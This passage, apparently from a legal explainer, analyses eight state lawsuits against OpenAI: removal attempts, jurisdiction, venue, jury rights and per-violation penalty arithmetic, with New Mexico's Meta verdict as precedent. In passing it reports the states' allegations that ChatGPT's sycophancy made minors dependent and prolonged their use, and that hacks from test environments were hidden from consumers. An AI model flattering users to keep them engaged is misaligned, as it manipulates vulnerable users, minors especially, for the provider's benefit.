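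Together with the Nevada case, these rulings bind the federal trial courts in seven of the eight states. Kansas is in another circuit, but *AU Optronics* applies there too. OpenAI would be very unlikely to win with either version of the argument.

### Federal law inside a state claim

OpenAI chose a different argument in Florida. It said that Uthmeier's claims, though brought under Florida law, depended on a question of federal law.

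Normally a case arises under federal law only if the plaintiff's own claim does. A defense based on federal law isn't enough, even if the defendant is certain to raise it. But in *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed the removal to federal court of a claim under state property law. The IRS had seized Grable's land and sold it to Darue. Grable sued to get the land back, saying the IRS had not notified it in the way federal law required. The only real dispute was what that federal requirement meant, and the government needed a clear answer because it sells seized land across the country.

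*Gunn v. Minton* (2013) turned this reasoning into a test with four requirements. The state claim must necessarily raise a federal issue, the parties must actually dispute that issue, it must be "substantial" (important to the federal system as a whole), and a federal court must be able to decide it without upsetting the division of work Congress intended between state and federal courts. In *Gunn*, a man sued his former lawyer for mishandling a patent case, and the court had to consider a point of patent law. The case belonged in state court because that point could decide the man's claim but mattered little to anyone else.

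OpenAI focused on one of the ten counts in the Florida complaint. In Count IV, Florida alleges that the company broke the state's deceptive practices act by collecting data from children under 13 without the notice and parental consent that COPPA requires. OpenAI argued that this count arose under federal law because it relied on COPPA, and that the whole case could therefore move to federal court. The company also argued that applying COPPA to AI was a novel question, according to Tom's Hardware. This was a reasonable argument that the issue was substantial, because an answer could affect every AI company with young users.

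Uthmeier moved to remand on July 10. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). WQCS reports that Florida said it was making no COPPA claim and that its complaint expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The state described the alleged COPPA violations as only one of several theories under the Florida statute, alongside deceptive statements about safety warnings, product testing and reliability.

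The disclaimer was probably the less useful part of Florida's answer, because a state can't avoid federal court just by putting a state label on a claim that depends on federal law. But if Florida could win the same claim without proving a COPPA violation, the claim didn't necessarily raise a federal issue and so failed the first requirement in *Gunn*. *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986) also helped Florida. Families in that case said that a drug company had been negligent partly because it had broken federal labeling law, and the Supreme Court held that this did not make their state-law suit a federal one.

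OpenAI could answer that, unlike the families in *Merrell Dow*, who had no federal claim to bring, states can sue to enforce COPPA, and Congress required them to do so in federal court. On that view, Florida was enforcing COPPA in a court that Congress had not allowed. This argument is stronger than Florida's description of it suggests, but OpenAI would still have to overcome the fact that Florida brought its claim under a different statute.

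Judge Aileen Cannon had the case in Fort Pierce, and briefing closed on July 31. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the court sent the case back in September because it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The court also found that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under this doctrine, courts treat a state claim as a federal one from the start in the few areas where federal law so fully replaces state law, such as certain disputes over employee benefits. The court sent back the claims against both Altman and the company, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

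The removal still held up Florida's case for about ten weeks, during which the state judge could do nothing. On September 28, within three weeks of news of the remand, Uthmeier asked the Florida court for a temporary injunction (Digital Policy Alert, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, 2026). He wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT while the case continues, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI releases models so often that a ten-week delay can be valuable to it even if the removal fails.

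OpenAI would find it even harder to move the eight October suits to federal court if they don't rely on COPPA at all. But any complaint that uses COPPA to judge whether OpenAI had proper consent for children's data would let the company repeat its Florida argument. In the western states, OpenAI would also have to deal with the Nevada ruling, which held that references to federal lending rules in a state consumer claim did not make the case federal.

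An attorney general who lost on this point could still return to state court by amending the complaint to drop the COPPA theory and keep the accusation that OpenAI misled parents. In *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025), a pet owner dropped her federal claims after the defendant had moved the case to federal court. The Supreme Court held that the federal court then lost jurisdiction over her remaining state claims and had to send them back.

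### Acting under a federal officer

Congress also lets federal officials, and private parties "acting under" them, remove cases about their official work to federal court, so that local courts can't obstruct the federal government. A private defendant must have been helping a federal officer or agency carry out a federal duty, the lawsuit must relate to that work, and the defendant must have a plausible federal defense. A case can be removed this way even when all the plaintiff's claims are under state law.

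In *Watson v. Philip Morris* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't acting under the government just because it obeys the government's regulations, however detailed. Smokers had said that Philip Morris rigged the tests it used to advertise "light" cigarettes, and the company answered that federal regulators closely supervised those tests.

The Court was more generous to companies in *Chevron USA v. Plaquemines Parish* (2026). Louisiana parishes had sued oil companies over damage to the coast, and Chevron traced some of the disputed oil production to its work refining aviation fuel for the military in the Second World War. The Court found the connection close enough for removal to federal court, even though the federal contract covered refining and the parishes were complaining about how the company had produced the crude oil.

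After that ruling, OpenAI doesn't have to show that a federal contract required the exact conduct that a state complains about. OpenAI does have federal contracts, including one with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million that it won in 2025. But the states complain about what OpenAI told parents and other consumers about ChatGPT. In the Minnesota case, oil companies that had supplied the military were also accused of deceiving consumers, and the Eighth Circuit found no adequate link between their marketing and their federal work. *Chevron* may require some courts to view such links more favorably, but advertising a chatbot to families in Nebraska has little connection to a defense contract.

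Iowa's separate count about agents gives OpenAI a slightly stronger argument for moving that case to federal court. If OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities for a federal agency, it could argue that the count concerned federal work. A single removable claim of this kind can bring a whole case into federal court. Without evidence of such an arrangement, the argument would fail even under *Chevron*.

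OpenAI might include the argument anyway because it carries a right to appeal. The Fourth Circuit, which covers West Virginia, held in *City of Martinsville v. Express Scripts* (2025) that a remand order in such a case cannot take effect while the defendant appeals. McCuskey's suit could therefore stall for many months even if OpenAI eventually lost the argument.

### Whether a state court has power over a California company

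Even if all eight cases stay in state court, OpenAI can argue that a court in Montana or Arkansas lacks personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the company. It must raise this objection at the start or lose it. If OpenAI won, the court would dismiss the case, and the attorney general would have to sue somewhere else, most likely in California or Delaware.

OpenAI is at home in those two states, so the California Attorney General avoided the dispute by suing in San Francisco. A court in any other state needs a connection between the company, the state and the claims in the case.

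The leading modern decision comes from Montana, one of the eight states. In *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), a woman died when her Ford Explorer crashed in Montana. Ford had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and first sold it in Washington state, and a later owner had brought it to Montana. Ford argued that a Montana court could hear the case only if something Ford did in Montana had caused the accident. The Supreme Court rejected that argument without dissent. Ford had advertised, sold and repaired the same model in Montana for years, and a Montana resident had been hurt there, so the claim was related closely enough to Ford's business in the state for a Montana court to hear it.

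The eight attorneys general can make a similar argument. They are suing over their own residents' use of ChatGPT in their states, and over statements OpenAI made to win customers there. In some ways their position is stronger than the *Ford* plaintiffs', because a used car can end up in Montana without Ford's involvement, while OpenAI itself opens an account for each user and answers each question. In Florida's case, the attorney general similarly stresses that ChatGPT is widely available across the state "for Defendants' commercial benefit."

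OpenAI's best response is that it offers the same product everywhere and has not aimed it at Montana. The Court in *Ford* expressly declined to consider internet transactions, so this argument remains open. Courts have long hesitated to hold that anyone with a website can be sued wherever people can read it.

Social media companies have made the same objection in state consumer cases, with limited success. In 2023 an Indiana trial judge dismissed the state's suits against TikTok partly on this ground, but the Indiana Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 2024. Vermont's Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that Meta had deliberately sought business from Vermont users and advertisers and could be sued there. Neither ruling binds the eight states' courts, but both concerned large California-based platforms accused of misleading the public about young users' safety. OpenAI also charges many of its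 users directly.

The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of online business in *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025). A Californian accused Shopify, a Canadian company that runs payment systems for online shops, of secretly taking data from his phone. The full court held that he could sue it in California even though Shopify operated the same way nationwide. State judges in Arizona, Idaho and Montana don't have to follow a federal appeals court on this question, but they may find its reasoning persuasive.

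OpenAI is a group of companies, and a court needs jurisdiction over each defendant separately. The companies that run ChatGPT and bill its users will find it hard to contest jurisdiction. A nonprofit parent or an executive in San Francisco could more plausibly argue that their own dealings with Iowa were too limited, although a state can answer that they directed the deception. Such a dispute could take months without ending the main case. In Vermont, Meta's objection went to the state's highest court before the trial could proceed, nearly two years after the state sued.

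### The defense that federal law overrides the suits

OpenAI can also argue preemption, meaning that federal law overrides the state laws it has allegedly broken. The Constitution requires state judges to follow valid federal law when it conflicts with their own, so they can rule on this defense while the case stays in state court. OpenAI would usually raise it in a motion to dismiss. The judge would consider whether a federal statute explicitly displaces the state law, whether it is impossible to obey both, and whether the state law defeats what Congress was trying to do. If the defense succeeded against only some claims, the rest of the case would continue.

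Congress's inaction, which Kobach complained about, is also a problem for OpenAI, because it has to rely on older statutes written for other technologies. One of these, COPPA, overrides inconsistent state rules on children's data, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Jones v. Google* (2023) that it allows state claims over conduct it also forbids. If Montana's privacy claim would require roughly what COPPA already requires, OpenAI will struggle to show a conflict. A claim that imposed stricter requirements for children under 13 would be easier to attack.

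OpenAI may also invoke Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for material that other people post. That protection is poorly suited to ChatGPT, which writes its own answers, and even less suited to claims about OpenAI's own advertising.

The losing side can appeal a state judge's decision on these points within the state, and the US Supreme Court can then choose to review the federal question. Until it does, a judge in Boise could dismiss the claim about children's data while a judge in Phoenix lets nearly the same claim go to trial.

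## The choice of county and the right to a jury

If the eight cases stay in state court, jurors from the eight states may decide them. Nine days after the filings, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that by suing individually the attorneys general "aim to try these cases before local state juries."

The column names no source for this. It also compares separate suits with a joint settlement, which would never reach a jury, rather than with a joint suit. Hilgers had said much the same about a Nebraska jury, but none of the other seven states gave it as a reason in press coverage.

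The explanation holds only if the attorneys general could choose their courts and juries are likely to decide the cases there. They could choose their courts, but jury trials are much less certain. In Iowa and Nebraska, whose attorneys general were the two who explained the separate filings, a jury is unlikely to decide the main claims.

### Choosing a county

Venue is the county or district where a court hears a case. Jurors usually come from that area, so an attorney general who picks a county also picks the pool of jurors and narrows the range of possible judges.

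Five of the eight filed in the county that contains the state capital, where the attorney general's office is. Kansas's consumer protection act names Shawnee County, which contains Topeka, as a place to sue an out-of-state company that has no main office in Kansas. Bird had already filed her case against Meta in Polk County, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit Against Meta for Harming Iowa Children*.

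Griffin, Hilgers and McCuskey filed outside their state capitals. Griffin filed in Faulkner County, about 30 miles north of Little Rock. Hilgers filed in Buffalo County, more than 100 miles west of Lincoln, and McCuskey filed in Mason County, on the Ohio River.

The venue laws of all three states leave plenty of room for this when the defendant comes from outside the state:

- In Nebraska, if every defendant lives outside the state, the plaintiff can generally sue in any county.
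- In West Virginia, a plaintiff can sue an out-of-state corporation where it does business or where the claim arose. OpenAI has users all over the state, so McCuskey can argue that both descriptions fit Mason County.
- In Arkansas, the general venue law allows a suit in a county where a substantial part of the events took place. Griffin therefore needs a link to Faulkner County, such as residents who used ChatGPT there after seeing OpenAI's safety claims.

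OpenAI could object that a state sued in the wrong county. Its best chance is in Arkansas, where it can argue that nothing substantial happened in Faulkner County in particular. But winning would normally just move the case to another Arkansas county.

Griffin's choice of Faulkner County fits his habit of filing outside the capital. In 2023 he sued Meta in Polk County, Arkansas, and TikTok in Cleburne and Union counties. He later sued YouTube and its owners in Phillips County, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Lawsuit Against Google, YouTube, and Parent Company Alphabet*.

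West Virginia attorneys general had also sued companies in Mason County before the OpenAI case. Darrell McGraw sued a group of credit card companies there in 2011, and McCuskey sued Apple there in February 2026. Apple moved that case to federal court, but it went back to state court (Dickerson, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*, 2026). McCuskey doesn't always choose Mason County, though. Three weeks after suing OpenAI, he sued Snap over its My AI chatbot in Kanawha County, where the capital is (Bot Mutiny, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot*, 2026).

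Hilgers's choice of county is harder to explain. He sued General Motors over drivers' data in Lancaster County, which contains the state capital, under two of the three statutes he is now using against OpenAI, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against General Motors*.

None of the three has publicly explained the choice of county. Faulkner, Buffalo and Mason counties all vote more Republican than the capital counties of their states, but it is not clear that a more Republican jury would be harder on a technology company. The choice could also have a practical reason, such as a shorter wait for trial or an affected family nearby.

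The counties also differ in how their judges are chosen. In Arkansas and West Virginia, local voters elect trial judges in nonpartisan elections. In Nebraska, the governor appoints them from a nominating commission's list, and voters later decide whether to keep them. An attorney general can choose the county but normally can't choose the judge, though in a county with only a few judges it is fairly easy to guess who might get the case.

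### When a judge decides alone

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to a jury in many civil cases in federal court, but the Supreme Court held in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railroad v. Bombolis* (1916) that it does not bind the states. Each state has its own jury guarantee, and these guarantees mostly preserve the right as it stood when the state adopted its constitution.

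American courts once followed the English division between law and equity. A person who wanted money for an injury sued "at law" and could have a jury. A person who wanted an order, such as an injunction, went to a court of equity, where a judge decided the case without a jury. Most states have since merged the two kinds of court, but the old division still determines who gets a jury.

Modern consumer protection statutes don't fall clearly under either law or equity. Legislatures passed most of them in the 1960s and 1970s, so a court has to ask which older kind of lawsuit a claim under them most resembles. An injunction against misleading advertising belongs to equity. Civil penalties are harder to classify, because English governments used to recover penalties through an ordinary suit for debt, which a jury could hear.

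California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that a judge rather than a jury decides cases the government brings under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, even if it wants penalties as well as an injunction. The court noted that most courts in other states had reached the same result under similar statutes. Texas is an exception. Its Supreme Court held in *State v. Credit Bureau of Laredo* (1975) that a defendant facing civil penalties in a consumer case had a right to a jury.

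#### Iowa, Nebraska, West Virginia and Idaho

Iowa has the clearest rule of the eight. Its consumer fraud statute, section 714.16 of the Iowa Code, provides that a civil action under it "shall be by equitable proceedings." In *State ex rel. Miller v. Vertrue* (2013), the attorney general's suit against a seller of membership programs, the Iowa Supreme Court treated the whole case as one in equity, including the penalties. A judge rather than a jury will therefore probably decide Bird's main claim.

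Iowa's separate count on the testing of autonomous agents could go to a jury, depending on its legal basis. If the count accuses OpenAI of an unfair practice under the same statute, the judge decides it too, but a jury would decide a negligence claim for money.

Hilgers may also have trouble getting a jury. Under Nebraska's statutes, a jury decides the facts in a suit "for the recovery of money" unless the parties waive it, while a judge decides most other cases. Hilgers wants both monetary penalties and an injunction. When a suit seeks both, Nebraska courts look at its main purpose. In *State ex rel. Stenberg v. Consumer's Choice Foods* (2008), the state's Supreme Court reviewed an attorney general's consumer protection suit as an equity case, a type tried without a jury.

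Hilgers could argue that his case is different because it is mainly about penalties, or that the new design code for children's online services, which courts have had little chance to interpret, carries its own right to a jury. He could also ask the judge to send particular questions to a jury, which Nebraska law allows. A Nebraska jury is therefore still possible, but filing in Nebraska probably isn't enough to get one, although Hilgers spoke as if it would be.

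West Virginia's practice also favors trial by a judge. In 2022 the state tried consumer protection and public nuisance claims against several opioid makers in Charleston without a jury, and the companies settled before the judge ruled. McCuskey could still argue that his demand for penalties is a legal claim that carries a right to a jury, since the state's constitution protects that right in ordinary suits for money.

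Idaho's constitution says the right to a jury "shall remain inviolate," but the state's courts don't extend that right to equitable claims. A judge would decide Labrador's request for an injunction and, if Idaho follows the majority approach, probably the penalties as well.

#### Arkansas, Kansas, Arizona and Montana

Griffin has the best chance of getting a jury. In 2012 an Arkansas jury found that Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen had broken the state's deceptive trade practices act in marketing the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. The judge then set penalties of more than $1.2 billion, mostly under a Medicaid fraud law. The state's Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2014, but for reasons unrelated to the use of a jury.

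Griffin also has a second route to a jury. According to Zweifel-Keegan, his complaint includes negligence, public nuisance and defective design. Juries have always heard negligence and defective design claims for money. In a public nuisance case, a jury normally decides on damages, but a judge decides whether to order the company to clean up the problem.

If a jury decides whether OpenAI tested ChatGPT carelessly, the judge may have to accept its answer when ruling on other claims that depend on the same facts. States differ on how far a jury's findings bind the judge. Griffin would also first have to keep the negligence claim from being dismissed, since OpenAI can argue that the state itself suffered no injury that negligence law compensates.

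Kansas juries often hear consumers' deception claims under the state's consumer protection act. That helps Kobach, although a court could treat a suit by the state differently. Under the act, the judge decides whether a practice was "unconscionable" (grossly unfair), so a Kansas jury might hear only part of the case.

The Arizona and Montana constitutions both protect jury trials, but whether that right covers an attorney general's suit for penalties appears unsettled in both states. All five of the Arizona counts that Zweifel-Keegan lists are consumer protection claims about deception or unfairness, so Mayes has no negligence claim to fall back on if a court finds no right to a jury under the statute. Knudsen's privacy claim in Montana doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because it also rests on a modern statute.

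The table shows the likely position in each state. A formal jury demand is a written request made in the complaint or later. Press coverage does not mention one in any of the eight cases, but that is weak evidence of whether the states want juries. In Arkansas, for example, a party can wait until 20 days before trial to make the demand. OpenAI can also demand a jury wherever the right exists.

| State | Jury demanded? | Jury available on the consumer protection claim? | Claims most likely to bring in a jury |
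|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Not reported | Unsettled | Penalties for deception or unfairness |
| Arkansas | Not reported | Probably, on whether OpenAI broke the law | Negligence, defective design, deception |
| Idaho | Not reported | Probably not | Penalties, if the court separates them from the injunction |
| Iowa | Not reported | No | The count on agents, if it is a negligence claim for money |
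| Kansas | Not reported | Possibly, for deception | Deception, but not unconscionable practices |
| Montana | Not reported | Unsettled | Penalties under the consumer or privacy statute |
| Nebraska | Not reported, but Hilgers says he wants a jury | Probably not | Penalties, if the court sees the suit as mainly about money |
| West Virginia | Not reported | Probably not | Penalties, if the court treats them as a legal claim |

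Even where there is a jury, the judge decides a large part of the case. The states also want OpenAI to delete data and to stop testing advanced models until it has specific safeguards, according to Zweifel-Keegan. These are requests for court orders, so a judge would decide them in all eight states. In many states, the judge also sets the amount of any penalty after the jury finds that the defendant broke the law. In New Mexico's case against Meta, however, the jury set the penalty.

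### How far the local-jury explanation holds

A state that mainly wanted a jury might have preferred federal court. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the federal government sought civil penalties from a developer who had filled in wetlands. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury on whether he had broken the law, though the judge could set the amount of the penalty. Federal courts also follow federal rules on juries when they hear state-law claims, as the Court held in *Simler v. Conner* (1963). So if OpenAI managed to move Bird's case to federal court in Des Moines, either side could probably insist on a jury for the penalty claim, which neither can do in the state court Bird chose.

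Those federal jurors would be Iowans. A federal trial of Florida's case in Fort Pierce could also have had a jury of Floridians, drawn from several counties instead of one, although Tom's Hardware described OpenAI's attempt to move the case as a fight to keep it away from "a state jury."

State juries have one clear advantage for a plaintiff, which is that they don't always have to be unanimous. A federal jury does unless the parties agree otherwise, but nine of twelve jurors are enough in an Arkansas civil case and two-thirds are enough in Montana. The lower threshold makes a state jury attractive to Griffin, and to Knudsen if he can get one, but it doesn't help a state whose case goes to a judge.

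The local-jury explanation therefore fits Arkansas well and could be right for Kansas, Arizona and Montana. It fits Iowa poorly and is doubtful for Idaho and West Virginia. In Nebraska, it matches what Hilgers said he wanted, though he may not get it. An attorney general can file hoping to persuade a court to allow a jury, and can also mention a jury because voters like the idea.

The prospect of a local judge better explains the group as a whole, although none of the eight states has given this as a reason. By suing at home under state law, each can get a judge chosen under its own system, as long as the case stays out of federal court. In Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and West Virginia, that judge has to run in contested elections. The counties where Arizona, Iowa and Kansas filed use much the same appointment system as Nebraska.

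That judge has the most power in cases without a jury. In Iowa, a single judge in Des Moines would probably decide whether OpenAI deceived consumers, how much it should pay and what it must change. On appeal, the Iowa and Nebraska supreme courts review the facts of an equity case afresh, so an attorney general who wins such a case can't count on the deference that appeal courts normally give a jury's verdict.

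## Penalties and court orders under eight different laws

The eight states accuse OpenAI of much the same deception, but their laws set very different penalties for it. A Nebraska judge can fine OpenAI up to $2,000 per violation under two of the statutes Hilgers invokes and up to $50,000 under the third. The maximum is $40,000 under Iowa's main statute and $5,000 under Idaho's. A few of the states' laws also forbid things that the others don't cover.

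A joint complaint could have included all of these laws, just as the Meta complaint combined dozens of consumer protection statutes. But states that share a trial have to agree on how to use the time, and they tend to focus on what they have in common. Knudsen would have had trouble getting seven other states to give up trial time for a claim under Montana's privacy law.

| State | Statutes | Maximum civil penalty per violation | Added claims | Distinctive requests or arguments |
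|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer Fraud Act | $10,000 if willful | None reported | Separate count on unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice |
| Arkansas | Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | $10,000, plus $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person | Negligence, public nuisance, defective design | Refunds, damages, a halt to testing, a bar on self-improving models |
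| Idaho | Consumer Protection Act | $5,000 | None reported | Warning of "civilizational collapse" |
| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | $40,000, plus $5,000 if it hurt an older person | Separate count on testing autonomous agents | Higher penalties for harm to older residents |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | $10,000, plus $10,000 for older, disabled and some other consumers | None reported | None reported |
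| Montana | Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Act; Consumer Data Privacy Act | $10,000 if willful; $7,500 under the privacy act | Privacy | Limits on designs that prolong minors' use |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | $2,000 under the first two; $50,000 under the design code | Design of services for minors | None reported |
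| West Virginia | Consumer Credit and Protection Act | $5,000 if willful and repeated | None reported | None reported |

These are the statutory maximums, and a state may ask for less. Stan reports that Griffin wants the full $10,000 in Arkansas and the extra $10,000 where it applies.

Arizona, Montana and West Virginia allow these consumer protection penalties only for willful violations. In Arizona, a company acts willfully if it should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is easier to prove than deliberate lying. The insiders' warnings that the states cite help to show both that OpenAI's safety claims were false and that the company had reason to know it.

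### Claims that only some of the states bring

Griffin has the widest set of claims. His complaint runs to 73 pages and names eight OpenAI companies, according to Stan. His claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance come from the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. Griffin can win on them without proving that OpenAI deceived anyone, but they don't carry a fixed penalty per violation. A court would award damages for losses or, for a nuisance, order OpenAI to repair the harm.

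Arkansas's online privacy act gives Griffin another claim that doesn't depend on deception. He alleges that OpenAI collects children's data without proper age checks and keeps it too long. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Griffin also objects to OpenAI collecting data for targeted advertising and collecting data that doesn't fit its relationship with the child. Unlike COPPA, the act also protects teenagers up to 16. But it took effect in July 2026, so it covers only about three and a half months of OpenAI's conduct before the suit.

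Montana's legislature revised the state's privacy law in 2025 with what Privado's *US Privacy Laws* calls "a stronger focus on minors." Knudsen alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise location without consent. He also relies on a rule that a company needs consent before it uses a design feature to significantly increase or extend a minor's use of its product. The minor can give that consent, but a parent must give it for a younger child.

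That rule fits the sycophancy accusation unusually well. For an ordinary deception claim, Knudsen would have to connect ChatGPT's flattery to something misleading that OpenAI said or hid. The privacy law would instead require him to show that the flattery was a design feature, that it kept minors talking for significantly longer, and that nobody had consented. OpenAI can answer that sycophancy was an unwanted result of training, and that the company never used it "to" extend anyone's use. The case could depend on whether the word "to" requires a purpose or only an effect.

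Nebraska's design code also regulates how a service works. For example, it requires companies to let minors turn off features that encourage compulsive use. Its $50,000 maximum is 25 times what Hilgers can get under his other two statutes, which is reason enough to include it. Like the Arkansas act, the code is new. It took effect in January 2026, so it doesn't cover most of ChatGPT's history.

Bird is asking for higher penalties over harm to older Iowans. To support that request, she says in the petition that OpenAI actively seeks older users and has held events to teach them AI skills, Zweifel-Keegan reports. The announcement at the Iowa Capitol focused mainly on parents and children, but this part of her case has little to do with them, and harm to a teenager can't trigger Iowa's extra penalty, however serious it is.

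Mayes has only a consumer protection statute, but she divides her case into five counts. Three allege deception:

- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings
- hiding the use of sycophancy and humanlike behavior to make users dependent
- failing to secure test environments and hiding the resulting hacks from consumers

The other two allege unfairness. One alleges that OpenAI designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing. The other concerns unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice from a chatbot.

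A practice can be unfair even if the company is open about it. In general, a state has to show that the practice causes consumers substantial harm, that they can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. OpenAI could therefore correct every statement on its website and still have to defend the two unfairness counts. Those counts also give a judge a better basis for ordering changes to ChatGPT itself, since a judge can often remedy deception by making the company tell the truth.

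### What counts as one violation

With a maximum of $10,000 per violation, the amount OpenAI might owe depends largely on what counts as a violation. The state could count each user, each misleading advertisement, each harmful conversation or each day that the deception lasted.

Kansas's statute allows two of these methods. If the state ties a violation to a specific consumer transaction, each transaction counts as a separate violation, and if the violation is a continuing practice with no identifiable transaction, each day does.

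OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Kobach sued 1,414 days later. Suppose a judge found that OpenAI had misled Kansans for that whole period, and that no time limit excluded the early years. Counting by the day, the maximum for one continuing practice would be:

1,414 days × $10,000 = $14.14 million

Now suppose Kobach persuaded the judge to count users, and that 300,000 Kansans, about a tenth of the population, had used ChatGPT. That number is only an illustration. The maximum would be:

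300,000 users × $10,000 = $3 billion

The total counted by user is more than 200 times the total counted by day, for the same conduct under the same law. Proving five separate practices would raise the total by day to about $71 million, still far below the total by user.

OpenAI could reasonably object to counting every user, because Kansas defines a consumer transaction as one "for value" and most people use ChatGPT without paying. If only 30,000 of the 300,000 were subscribers, the maximum would fall to $300 million. Kobach could reply that free users' data counts as value, or that the statute also covers attempts to sell to them. Counting conversations instead of users would raise the maximum to $30 billion if each of the 300,000 users had ten, though it is hard to imagine a judge imposing that much.

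Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act limits this kind of multiplication. A course of conduct doesn't become several violations merely because the company repeats it to more than one person. If OpenAI told a million Iowans the same false thing, Bird could have just one violation, worth up to $40,000. She can try to argue for more, for instance by treating each misleading statement or each new model as a separate course of conduct. Twenty violations would be worth up to $800,000, plus any extra for older victims. Iowa could therefore end up with the smallest penalty of the eight states, even though its general maximum per violation is the highest.

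Arkansas's Risperdal case shows how much the penalty for a single marketing campaign can depend on what the judge counts as a violation. Under the deceptive practices act, the judge counted 4,569 copies of a misleading letter to doctors at $2,500 each, for about $11.4 million. Under the Medicaid fraud law, he counted 238,874 prescriptions at $5,000 each, for about $1.19 billion. Arkansas eventually lost both awards on appeal, for reasons other than the counting method.

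Some courts have approved large penalties based on advertising. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading communication, such as a brochure or a web page view. OpenAI's comparable communications would include its app store listing and safety pages, which many people in each state have presumably seen.

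A judge doesn't have to impose the maximum. Courts usually consider how serious the conduct was, whether the company acted in bad faith, and how large a penalty is needed to deter such conduct. The Constitution also limits penalties. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the ban on excessive fines applies to the states. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), an Arkansas case, the Court upheld a $75 penalty for a 66-cent overcharge. So a penalty can be many times larger than the customer's loss, but a total in the tens of billions for one small state would probably be unconstitutional.

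The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World raised the possibility of bankruptcy in the headline of its post about the eight suits. Penalties alone could bankrupt OpenAI only if several courts counted violations by user or by conversation and imposed close to the maximum for each. Penalties counted by day would be far too small.

The states are also asking OpenAI to give up its profits from child users, according to KWHN's *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Arizona's statute lets a judge take up to all of the gross receipts from an illegal practice, which could matter more than the penalty if the judge counts few violations. But OpenAI says most teenagers' use is educational and brief, and the company may not have earned much from them.

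### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico recently took this kind of case through trial. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in state court in 2023. His investigators had set up a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, and he said the account quickly filled with sexualized content and messages from predators, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

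Torrez argued that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had willfully violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and set civil penalties of $375 million. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* calls the case the template for the suits against OpenAI.

New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000 violations. One juror told reporters that the jurors had compromised on an estimate of how many teenagers Meta's platforms had affected, then applied the maximum to each violation. The count was therefore based on the number of young people, not of posts, days or false statements. The state had asked for more than five times the amount awarded.

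At each state's ordinary maximum penalty, the same count of 75,000 violations would cost OpenAI $750 million in Arkansas, $375 million in Idaho and $150 million under Nebraska's two general statutes. In Iowa, Bird probably couldn't use the count at all. Most of the eight states are also less certain than New Mexico of getting a jury, and a judge might be less willing than a jury to accept a rough estimate of how many users OpenAI misled.

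Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided a second phase of the New Mexico case, on public nuisance, without a jury. On August 6, 2026, he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among the state's young people. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the money is for treatment and prevention. The Piñon Post reports that $420 million will go to treatment and the remaining $147 million to things like awareness, screening and evaluation.

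This money pays for abatement, which means repairing the harm that a nuisance causes. It is not a penalty, so the judge based the amount on the cost of repair rather than on a count of violations. Arkansas is the only one of the eight states that press coverage identifies as claiming public nuisance, and Griffin can ask for both kinds of money that Torrez won. Mayes can copy only the first part of the New Mexico case, although Arizona's statute also lets her seek refunds and profits.

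Courts don't always accept nuisance claims about products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. Griffin will have to persuade the Arkansas courts to read nuisance law more broadly.

Biedscheid also ordered Meta to change how it operates in New Mexico. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* that the measures will apply over the next five years. Meta has to keep improving its tools for estimating users' ages, and within two years it must try to build a model better at spotting children under 13. It also has to make underage accounts easier to report and set up a way for schools to flag them.

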